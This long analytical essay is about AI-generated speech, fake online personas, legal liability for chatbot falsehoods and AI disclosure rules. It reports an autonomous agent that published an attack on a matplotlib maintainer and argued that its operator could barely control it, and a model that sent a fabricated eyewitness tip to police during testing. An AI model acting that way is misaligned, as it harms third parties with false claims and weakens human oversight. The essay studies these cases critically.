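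What happened after the attack is easier to judge. The operator kept the agent running for six days and did not explain why. An operator can switch an agent off, though the agent had argued in a GitHub comment that an operator can do little more than add a note to the instructions, and so has less control than an employer, who can discipline or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh asked the operator to switch the agent off, and the account then went quiet.

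The operator seems to have faced no public consequences. Shambaugh had found clues to the person's location and background but withheld them because he did not want a witch hunt. The technical setup would also have made the operator harder to trace. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

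The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair with quotations that Shambaugh had never given, which AI had invented when a reporter used it. Ars Technica withdrew the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Shambaugh cites this as the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. AI had produced false material about him twice within days. Ars Technica had to answer for its article as a named publication, while the unnamed operator in the earlier case could choose how much to reveal.

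### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the form's name and contact fields blank.

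The tip imitated eyewitness testimony, though the model had witnessed nothing. It did little damage, because the site's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October.

Anthropic described the wider group of incidents two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their case and said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from submitting false information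 to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training and had restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

Nobody at Anthropic had approved the tip's wording or chosen its subject, and the company had not given the model a goal that a murder tip would serve. It would be odd to say that Anthropic told the police it had seen a suspect. Yet there was no real dispute that Anthropic should explain the tip, since it was running the test. The operator of the matplotlib agent was responsible for much the same reason, although Anthropic, unlike that operator, has a name it cannot easily replace.

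A valuable reputation gives a company a reason to behave well after a failure becomes public, but it can also give the company a reason to hide the failure. The police had a form with no name on it, and they would probably never have connected it to an AI company if Anthropic had said nothing. Anthropic's decision to come forward is some evidence that large developers will accept responsibility, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because incidents that companies keep to themselves do not reach the newspapers.

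### Whom courts have held responsible

Courts have mostly been able to avoid deciding whether a machine can assert something. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

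Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It held the airline responsible as the chatbot's operator, without needing to know which developer had built the software.

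OpenAI won a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in a Georgia trial court. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false answer in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, doubted the answer, and soon established that it was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had suffered no damages and had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the stricter standard for defaming a public figure.

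The results conflict less than they seem to, because Moffatt believed an airline about its own fares and lost money as a result, while the journalist did not believe ChatGPT and published nothing. But the Georgia court gave warnings a worrying amount of weight. A general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes disclaims every statement in advance without indicating which ones to doubt. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares such notices with the companies' advertising. Google, for instance, introduced its chatbot Bard as a "creative and helpful collaborator" while warning that it might give inaccurate responses. If a warning were always enough to avoid liability, a company could profit from users' trust and then blame them for trusting it.

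Other American claimants have had stronger cases than Walters. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta apologised, settled, and took him on as an adviser on political bias, but the settlement set no precedent for later claimants. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because its AI-written search summaries said that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result, a kind of harm that Walters could not show.

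German courts have been more willing to attribute a machine's words to the company that runs it. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice considered Google search suggestions that linked a businessman's name to fraud and Scientology. It held that Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance but did have to act once someone told it about a violation. Wachter and colleagues think these suggestions closely resemble a language model's answers, and regard the case as the most promising basis for wider duties. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business-information site responsible after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The site could not excuse itself by saying the process was automatic, because it had chosen to use the software.

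In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary order barring xAI from repeating a false claim made by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted from its own account on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement, which comes close to proxy assertion, although nobody at xAI had approved the post. German claimants can also get an order to stop a false statement without proving that anyone was careless, so a correction is easier to obtain than compensation.

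None of these cases deals well with small errors that affect many people. Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for confident answers with subtle mistakes, oversimplifications or misleading references, which gradually damage shared knowledge. If a chatbot tells 50,000 households that a water filter works slightly better than it does, perhaps no household loses enough to sue. Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for developers to reduce careless speech, partly by changing what they design their models to do. This duty would apply even if no injured person could be found, but someone would have to decide what counts as accurate on disputed subjects.

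A proposal in the US Congress would address cases like the Philadelphia tip more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Someone harmed by a false tip would not need to show that anyone intended the model to send it. Vague instructions would protect a developer less, because lack of intent would be part of the claim and no longer a defence.

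The matplotlib agent would be a harder case for this clause. Its operator used models from several companies, so Shambaugh would have to find out which company's model wrote the attack. If the operator secretly ordered it, the company could argue that the action was intended. Developer liability gives a victim somebody to sue who has money and a known address, but it may make operators less careful if they expect the developer to pay.

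All the claimants in these lawsuits knew whom to sue. Shambaugh could in principle have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over its records of the account. That would have taken time and money, and the records might have led only to a disposable email address.

### The record of a named assistant

A well-known chatbot may be more accountable than a human stranger, even though a person has a reputation to lose and an AI system apparently does not. The resident who asks a passer-by whether boiling removes lead will probably never see that person again, and nobody keeps a record of what passers-by say. Anyone can put a thousand questions to ChatGPT, publish the errors, and repeat the test next month, and OpenAI cannot escape a bad result by changing its name.

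NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that, before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. In October, 14% of their answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

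Differences this large matter to a voter. If errors were independent, someone who asked five such questions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer from Claude and a 41% chance from ChatGPT. Both risks are high, but a voter who knew them could choose the more accurate chatbot or ask the election office instead. Hardly anyone could compare the accuracy of two strangers outside a polling station in this way.

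Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, and the nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the website. Testers, companies and readers could argue about the same set of answers, which is a large part of holding a speaker accountable. If Microsoft did fix the errors, it could do so for all its users at once, whereas mistaken passers-by have to be corrected one at a time.

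Anthropic's objection identifies a weakness in such records, even if it does not explain this result. A chatbot's name can cover several products with different safeguards, and its developer may replace the underlying model within weeks, so a score from October may not apply to the chatbot that a voter consults in November. A good score on polling hours is also little evidence of how accurately the chatbot answers questions about lead, or of how it responds when a user objects. The argument works best for subjects that somebody tests regularly and for users who see the results. It also depends on enough customers caring about accuracy, since a company loses little from a bad score if its customers stay.

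The argument does not extend to the tap-water account, even if the account runs on the same model as a famous chatbot. Readers see only a username, so they cannot look up the model's record, and discovering a false post does not hurt the developer's reputation. The developer might still help if the operator uses the model through the developer's servers, because it can then see what the operator is doing and close the operator's account. But it may not know that a paragraph about lead, one of millions the model produces that day, will appear on a message board as the words of a worried parent. The operator can also divide the work among models from different developers, as the matplotlib agent's operator did.

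Developers have even less control over models that anyone can download. The seller could run one on a computer at home, where the developer cannot see the posts, correct the model or withdraw it. The seller could also train it further on frightening posts about water, and tests of the original would then reveal little about how the altered model behaves. Wachter and colleagues quote Meta's rules for Llama 2, which forbid users to present its output as human-generated. A seller willing to lie to a whole town will probably ignore those rules, and Meta would struggle to find out.

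Gemma, a model that Google lets people download, invented a rape allegation against Senator Marsha Blackburn. Within days of her complaint, in November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. It could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

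## How fake persons weaken other people's testimony

Suppose the town finds out that software wrote the tap-water posts. A week later, a mother who lives there posts that a test found lead in her daughter's blood. She is telling the truth and never read the fake posts, but they have made her harder to believe, and several neighbours assume she is another bot.

Fake persons can interfere with all three things that philosophers usually require for knowledge, and Harris sorts the harm by which of the three is affected. To know that the water contains lead, a resident must believe it, the belief must be true, and it must have warrant, which is whatever separates knowledge from a lucky guess.

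### False beliefs, misplaced doubt and weaker evidence

Harris calls the risk of false belief the deceptive threat. Fake persons can spread false claims about lead, but they can also mislead people about what others think. When an account shares a news story, readers may take this as a sign that a real person found it credible. Harris calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is. If two hundred fake accounts shared an accurate article about old pipes, residents would learn nothing false about the pipes, but they would overestimate how many of their neighbors were worried about them.

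Fake persons can weaken the testimony of whole groups. Harris mentions white supremacists who posed as black Twitter users to give a false impression of what black people think. In another example, an imaginary man called Tim often encounters trolls and bots online but has never heard of them. He would reasonably conclude that ordinary people are careless with the truth.

The mother faces what Harris calls the sceptical threat, in which people fail to believe something true. Anyone who knows about bots can easily dismiss an unwelcome claim, and its popularity, as the work of bots. Residents who trust the water company will find this especially tempting. Tim may doubt the mother too, even though he never suspects that she is a bot, because he has learned from bots that people who post about their children's health tend to make things up.

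The epistemic threat remains even if a resident believes the mother. Harris compares fake persons to species that mimic other species. Where mimics are common, an animal's markings are weaker evidence of what it is. Similarly, if operators routinely invent profiles with a name, a job and photographs of the local school, such a profile is weaker evidence of a real parent. A resident who would have believed a bot just as readily was arguably lucky that the mother was real, and so does not know that the girl has lead in her blood.

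Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes can have this effect even when none are present, as long as their presence is likely. A message board could therefore have the problem even if all its members were real. This seems right for a board that anyone can join in a minute, but much less plausible for a parents' group whose members have met.

Guarding against one of these threats tends to make another worse. If the resident believes fewer strangers, bots will fool the resident less often, but the resident will also disbelieve more real parents. Believing more strangers has the opposite effect. Neither change makes a profile better evidence, just as adjusting a smoke alarm's sensitivity shifts the balance between missed fires and false alarms without improving the sensor.

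Public warnings do similar harm. Harris points out that news about the Internet Research Agency's trolls reached far more people than the trolls did, and plausibly reduced trust in real people online.

Harris argues that the resident would shut out people who have no other platform by ignoring all online strangers, and that nobody can simply choose not to be influenced by what they read. Learning to recognise fake persons would not be enough, because no reader can inspect tens of thousands of likes. Harris has more hope for technology that shows readers how much of a post's popularity comes from fake accounts.

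### Whether fake accounts have a reason to be truthful

An account that nobody believes is useless to its operator, so it might seem that even a dishonest operator has to post the truth most of the time. Propagandists do sometimes spread accurate information to build credibility for a later lie, a strategy known as "pre-propaganda".

One of Harris's three replies is that the accurate posts still help the operator deceive people about whatever the operator cares about. Harris concedes that such an account might do more good than harm if it spread enough truth beforehand.

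Another reply is that an account only has to seem truthful to its audience. People who already think the water company is lying will trust an account more if it repeats the accusation, whether or not the accusation is true. Most readers also never check an account's history. They look at its biography, picture and follower count, all of which an operator can fake.

The last reply is that an operator can abandon an account that loses its credibility. This is less convincing in communities that make newcomers earn trust. But many platforms constantly show people posts from accounts they have never seen before, and there an account's record, good or bad, makes little difference to it.

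The objection also overlooks that fake accounts can mislead people about what others think. An operator could run two hundred accounts that never posted a false sentence, and townspeople would still be wrong about how many residents agreed.

### What an endorsement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an endorsement supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a real user who reads a claim endorses it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so one endorsement triples the odds that the claim is true.

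Now suppose that a fraction f of the accounts are fake and endorse everything. The ratio becomes

(0.6 × (1 - f) + f) / (0.2 × (1 - f) + f).

If half the accounts are fake, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. The table shows the effect on a resident who initially gives the claim about lead a 10% chance of being true. The last column assumes that each account is real or fake independently of the others.

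| Share of fake accounts | Likelihood ratio of one endorsement | Resident's belief after one endorsement | Endorsements needed to match one from a user known to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 25% | 1 |
| One tenth | 2.29 | 20% | 2 |
| Half | 1.33 | 13% | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 1.04 | 10% | 26 |

The real users in this example are as careful as before, but when nine tenths of the accounts are fake, it takes 26 endorsements to persuade the resident as much as one used to.

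Fake accounts do not make silence weaker evidence. Because the fakes endorse everything, an account that reads the claim and does not endorse it must be real, so its silence halves the odds that the claim is true, however many fakes there are. But websites usually show only who liked a post, not who read it without liking it.

Fakes that endorsed only false claims would be easier to deal with. With half the accounts fake, an endorsement would have a ratio of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and a resident who knew this would treat endorsements as evidence against a claim. An operator therefore has a reason to endorse some true claims, as the objection about credibility suggests. But this only disguises the fakes, and even if they endorsed every true claim as well, the ratio would rise no higher than 1.33.

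### Five witnesses or one operator

The same numbers show why it matters who runs the accounts. Suppose five accounts have read the claim about lead and all endorse it. If they belong to five real people who judged the matter independently, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and the resident's belief should rise from 10% to about 96%.

If one real person runs all five accounts and makes one honest judgement, the accounts count as one endorsement and the resident should stop at 25%. If the operator would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the resident has learned nothing and should stay at 10%.

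The resident usually doesn't know which of these is the case, and even a small suspicion can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the five are independent and a 1% chance that one operator runs them all and endorses everything. The ratio falls from 243 to about 8.4, and the resident's belief falls from 96% to 48%. This happens because five independent people would all endorse a true claim only about 8% of the time and a false one about once in 3,000 times, while the operator produces five endorsements every time, whether the claim is true or false.

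The possibility of fake persons can weaken real testimony even when nobody has created any. If five real parents agree about the water, their combined testimony loses most of its weight because somebody could have invented them. They could recover that weight by showing that they are separate people, for instance by attending a council meeting.

### Distrust of human authors

These calculations concern what readers should believe. Experiments suggest that suspicion of AI affects how people see human authors, though the evidence covers less than the argument does.

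Jakesch and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Participants did not distrust the hosts when they thought AI had written all the profiles. When they thought AI had written only some of them, they distrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed to be. Message boards also mix human and AI writing, so their honest members may be worse off than people in a place where everyone openly uses AI.

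Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied people who chatted with the help of automatically suggested replies. Using the suggestions led conversation partners to rate each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using the suggestions. Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so some participants may have suspected a partner because they already disliked that partner's messages.

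Both experiments were about people who might have had help with their writing. The mother's neighbours doubt that she exists, which is a more serious suspicion. Neither experiment measured whether readers stopped believing true factual claims.

Distrust probably hurts unknown speakers more than well-known ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that when AI-written posts flood a platform, readers and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. A mother with no following might then lose her audience, while a mayor would keep his or hers. They add that this shift could also benefit professional journalism and other outlets that answer for what they publish.

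### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that people get from dismissing true evidence as fake. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a denial is credible in proportion to how common people think fabrication is. Suppose residents think that 30% of leaked recordings are fake and have no way to test one. If a water-company manager is genuinely recorded admitting that he hid test results, he can claim that the recording is fake and expect residents to think there is a 30% chance he is telling the truth.

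Fake content can therefore weaken the reputational check even on people who use their real names. The manager cannot easily replace his name, so c in the toy calculation is high. But he loses credibility only if people accept the proof that he lied, and being able to call that proof fake lowers p. In *Real Fakes*, Harris applies this to politicians, who have less reason to avoid lying if they can dismiss any video that would expose them.

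Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They proposed that calling a true story fake could help a politician either by making people unsure what happened or by rallying supporters against the politician's opponents. In the 2023 preprint, they report that both kinds of denial raised support for the politician across partisan subgroups, and raised it more than apologising or staying silent did.

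The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. However, the experiments predate the video generators of 2026, and viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may be more willing to believe a denial. The denials also did not reduce general trust in the media, which is evidence against the idea that every false claim of fakery makes people more cynical about everything. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the study, adds that fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain in one experiment. A town without a local newspaper, though, may have nobody to do the checking.

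A denial can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander who is shown in a video giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges at the International Criminal Court do not believe him, they may have to hear expensive expert witnesses, and the delay can help him. Ordinary audiences can also make such denials on someone else's behalf. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people in Sudan reject genuine material as fake, and finds that motivated reasoning explains the public reaction better than other accounts do.

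All this research concerns recordings and news reports. A company could probably dismiss twenty real parents as bots in much the same way, and Schroeder and colleagues expect people to use such false accusations to discredit individuals. They also suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that one crowd was fake start to doubt others.

### Coordinated AI accounts in 2026

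Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. These agents can also work across several platforms. Earlier bot networks tended to repeat themselves, so investigators could look for accounts that posted the same thing at nearly the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models make such surface signs easy to avoid.

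In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and invented personas.

Some recent campaigns come fairly close. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, summarising a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to US officials, the agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. One Israeli company, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and got about 1,000 working. Its agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company said this was defensive research and that the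 agents' comments were not very successful.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to run about 70 fake local news sites with invented journalists. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the sites' articles. The agency took whichever political side its customers paid for, and sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Investigators noticed that several sites had published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

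In an earlier case, Anthropic found an operation that also used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. Such accounts can endorse those posts without writing anything.

Other operators use the names of real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute.

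### Reach, deception and persuasion

The number of accounts in a campaign does not show how many real people saw the posts (reach), whether they mistook the accounts for independent people (deception), or whether they changed their minds (persuasion). A campaign can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Most of the documented campaigns had little reach. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic saw little engagement from real readers. It placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread, because nothing had moved beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It gave the same rating to a network of about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The Burke Institute's posts typically had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000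 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which requires some sign of a real audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

These ratings may make such campaigns look weaker than they are. AI companies can report only the operations they catch, and Anthropic shut down the French network before it could build an audience. IntelEye's agents ran on a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so DeepSeek may not have seen what they were doing.

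View counts can also overstate an audience. The Malaysian operators' software let them choose how many artificial views to give a politician, and one request was for a million.

A false consensus seen by a small online audience can still spread to people who are offline. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed. The people online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who could repeat the false consensus to everyone else. Someone who heard it on the radio could not inspect the profiles it came from.

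The evidence that fake persons deceive people is stronger than the evidence on how many people they reach. The Zurich accounts passed as human for months. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also cite a state-backed campaign that produced more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss in their credibility.

The best-known evidence on persuasion concerns human trolls. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Harris says the trolls interacted mainly with a small number of strongly partisan voters, whose minds were presumably hard to change. The study could have missed a small effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with claims that the trolls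 swung the election.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that cost and speed limited what human trolls could do, and that AI removes these limits. AI agents could also test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. This might make the messages more persuasive, but it does not ensure that people see them. The French network could produce almost unlimited text and still had few readers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

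Fake accounts can weaken other people's testimony without persuading anyone. In the endorsement calculation, their effect depends on their share of the accounts that a reader sees, which varies greatly with where they post. The French network's 250 commenters are a negligible fraction of X. If they joined a town message board with 400 real members and endorsed everything, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement there would fall from 3 to about 1.5.

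## Telling audiences that a speaker is an AI

Undeclared bots make it harder for a mother to convince her neighbours that her daughter has lead in her blood. Several governments now require bots to declare themselves in some form, so that readers know which accounts to discount. But a notice that an account is a bot does not identify who is responsible for it, so her town still has no one to complain to.

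### Three kinds of disclosure

Suppose the tap-water account adds "I am an AI" to its profile. Readers can discount what it says about its life in the town, but they still don't know who runs it. If the lead level it reported turns out to be false, the operator can open another account with the same truthful notice.

A notice that "this content was made with AI" describes the post rather than the speaker. It would be true of a fake photograph of brown water, a machine translation of a resident's Vietnamese post, and a council leaflet with an AI-generated picture of a tap. Readers cannot tell from it who decided to publish the content or whether anyone checked it.

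A notice that a particular bottled-water company is responsible for the account would help the town much more. Readers could see why the company might want to frighten them, they would know where to send complaints, and the company could not easily replace its name. Naming who is responsible works even if nobody mentions AI, as with a newspaper that answers for whatever it prints. Any of these notices could be false, but an account could truthfully put both AI notices on every post and still leave readers with nobody to hold responsible.

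### Fisher's case for labels

Labels may be worth having for other reasons. Fisher (2024) argues in *Something AI Should Tell You* that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, meaning any text, image, audio or video that generative AI has produced.

Part of the argument is about truth. People often use AI to depict things that never happened, and the results look like recordings. Audiences have learned to trust recordings because a camera responds mechanically to light. A drawing of brown water coming out of a tap persuades hardly anyone, but a synthetic photograph of it looks like evidence. Fisher accepts that this argument is weaker for text, because nothing records the world in writing as a camera does in pictures. For text, the case depends more on how language models go wrong. Readers can sometimes guess a human liar's motives, but a model that invents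 a reference has none, so readers need to run different checks.

Those checks work only if readers learn what a model's typical mistakes look like. Fisher is cautiously optimistic that they will. But the main example, invented references, dates from 2024. A reader who has learned to look for invented references may miss the errors of a newer model that looks up its sources and misreads them.

Fisher also thinks we value a novel partly because a person imagined it, and an opinion partly because a person holds it. If bots were promoting a change to Britain's voting system, citizens could reasonably discount them, because bots cannot vote. This seems the better argument in the case of the town's message board, because a council counting worried residents should ignore bots even when what they say is accurate.

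Fisher adds a more speculative concern. Assertion works because enough speakers are sincere, and undeclared language models would be like "fleets of undercover bullshitters" joining the conversation. If audiences stopped expecting sincerity from anyone, honest speakers would no longer be able to tell people things.

Fisher makes an exception for people who paste a chatbot's text into a post as their own. The text then becomes part of what they are saying, so it needs no label, and a platform could hardly enforce one. This is reasonable for a resident who posts under her own name, because her neighbours can ask her about it. It is less reasonable for the seller posting as "TapWatcher", because readers would have neither a label nor the seller's name.

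Labels also have drawbacks. They cost money to run, take effort to read, and can spoil a joke. In principle, Fisher would label only what a reasonable person might believe, so a picture of a lettuce with the face of Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, would need no label, but a picture of Truss in a lettuce suit would. Fisher suspects that platforms could not apply this distinction and would do better to label everything. A more serious risk is that people trust the labels more than they should and take unlabelled content at face value.

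### The same rules for people and machines

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, argue that platforms should decide what to remove by the harm it does, whatever produced it. One of their examples, based on an answer from Google's AI search summaries, is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The post is equally dangerous, or equally funny, whether someone pasted it from a chatbot or made it up.

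Special rules for AI content also tend to leave gaps. Meta's former policy on manipulated media covered only videos that showed people saying things they had not said, so it would not have covered a fake audio recording of a politician discussing electoral fraud.

Fisher and colleagues call labelling commendable but "a highly limited solution". People who want to deceive will not label their posts, and a sexual deepfake harms the woman it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake.

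Fisher co-wrote both papers, and they are compatible because labels inform readers while removal stops harm. Technology-neutral rules have an advantage for the town, because a moderator could delete a false post about lead without finding out who wrote it. But the moderator has to know that the post is false and, like the resident, can't taste lead in the water. If the test results take two weeks, the moderator must either leave up what may be a false alarm or delete what may be a true warning.

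A rule against harmful falsehoods would also not cover the two hundred fake accounts that shared an accurate article. Fisher and colleagues allow separate rules about behaviour, under which platforms could ban bots or show their posts to fewer people. They think a platform can consistently tolerate declared bots while aggressively removing undeclared ones. Bots have no right to free speech, so the only interest in favour of allowing them is that of people who want to read them. Bots have no duties either, but whoever sets up a bot account has a duty to monitor it. Enforcing that duty against the operator, and not just the account, requires finding the operator.

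### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2023 Atlantic essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People* compares AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money, and proposes severe penalties for creating them or passing them on. A system clearly labelled as AI would not be counterfeit, so the proposal is close to a labelling duty backed by criminal law.

The comparison with counterfeit money shows how the harm spreads to honest people, since forged banknotes also make shopkeepers doubt real ones. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement. A central bank issues every genuine banknote and can build in features that are hard to copy, but human speakers have no issuer who could do the same. Forging money also takes equipment and skill, while the seller can download a model at home. Severe penalties will deter the seller only if the police have a fair chance of identifying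 who runs the account.

### What the EU requires

The European Union relies on fines to enforce disclosure. Its disclosure rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets them, but do not bind the courts.

"Providers", the companies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, must design it so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This duty covers telephone assistants, chatbots and bots on social networks. Calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough. Providers can omit the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is an AI.

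"Deployers", roughly operators acting professionally, have two other duties. They must label deepfakes, which the Commission says include realistic images of people who do not exist, so an invented parent's profile photograph would probably count. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission lists public health and consumer safety among these matters, so this duty should cover the seller's posts about lead.

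The Commission expects an AI agent to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting" as well as its artificial nature, and it gives accountability as a reason. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was open about being an AI, but he did not know who ran it. He would have known if the agent had also made the second disclosure. The Commission's expectation may not survive a legal challenge, though, because the Act itself only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system.

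The labelling duties do not cover several kinds of speaker. A person acting for purely personal reasons does not have to label anything, even deepfakes on social media. The seller, who makes money from the posts, would have to label them, but an angry resident who used the same software to invent the same figure would not. A company is also not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI. The agency would have to label its posts about healthy homes, but the label would not reveal which bottled-water company had paid for them.

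The rules also exclude AI systems that exist solely for scientific research. One of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Researchers who wanted to repeat the Zurich experiment in the EU might try to rely on this exclusion, but a team that used a commercial model might not qualify. The exclusion also does not override research ethics.

Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Anyone can complain to the authorities. Experts expect technical gaps and a lack of common standards to make enforcement difficult, according to a Euronews report, *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026).

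### Editorial responsibility in place of a label

The EU accepts accountability as a substitute for disclosure when AI-generated text covers matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

For the review, the Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and another AI system cannot do the review. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find contact details for whoever is responsible.

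In the Commission's examples, a weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media has to label it, but a public agency that has an official approve its AI-generated safety warnings does not. The agency's readers never learn that AI was involved, but they know that someone checked the warning and which agency to blame if it is wrong. For a claim about lead in the water, knowing this is surely more useful than knowing that AI was involved.

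Fisher's exception for pasted text looks similar to the EU's exemption but requires less. Fisher does not require people who adopt a chatbot's words to have checked them, whereas a publisher who skips the check loses the EU's exemption. When Ars Technica published quotations that AI had invented, its readers knew whom to hold responsible, but an editor who had called Shambaugh would have caught the error. Under the Commission's reading, a known publisher would not be enough without a proper fact-check.

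The exemption does not cover deepfakes. A respected newspaper that publishes a synthetic picture of the treatment works must label it, even if its editors have checked it carefully. This fits Fisher's point about recordings, since readers would otherwise mistake the picture for a photograph.

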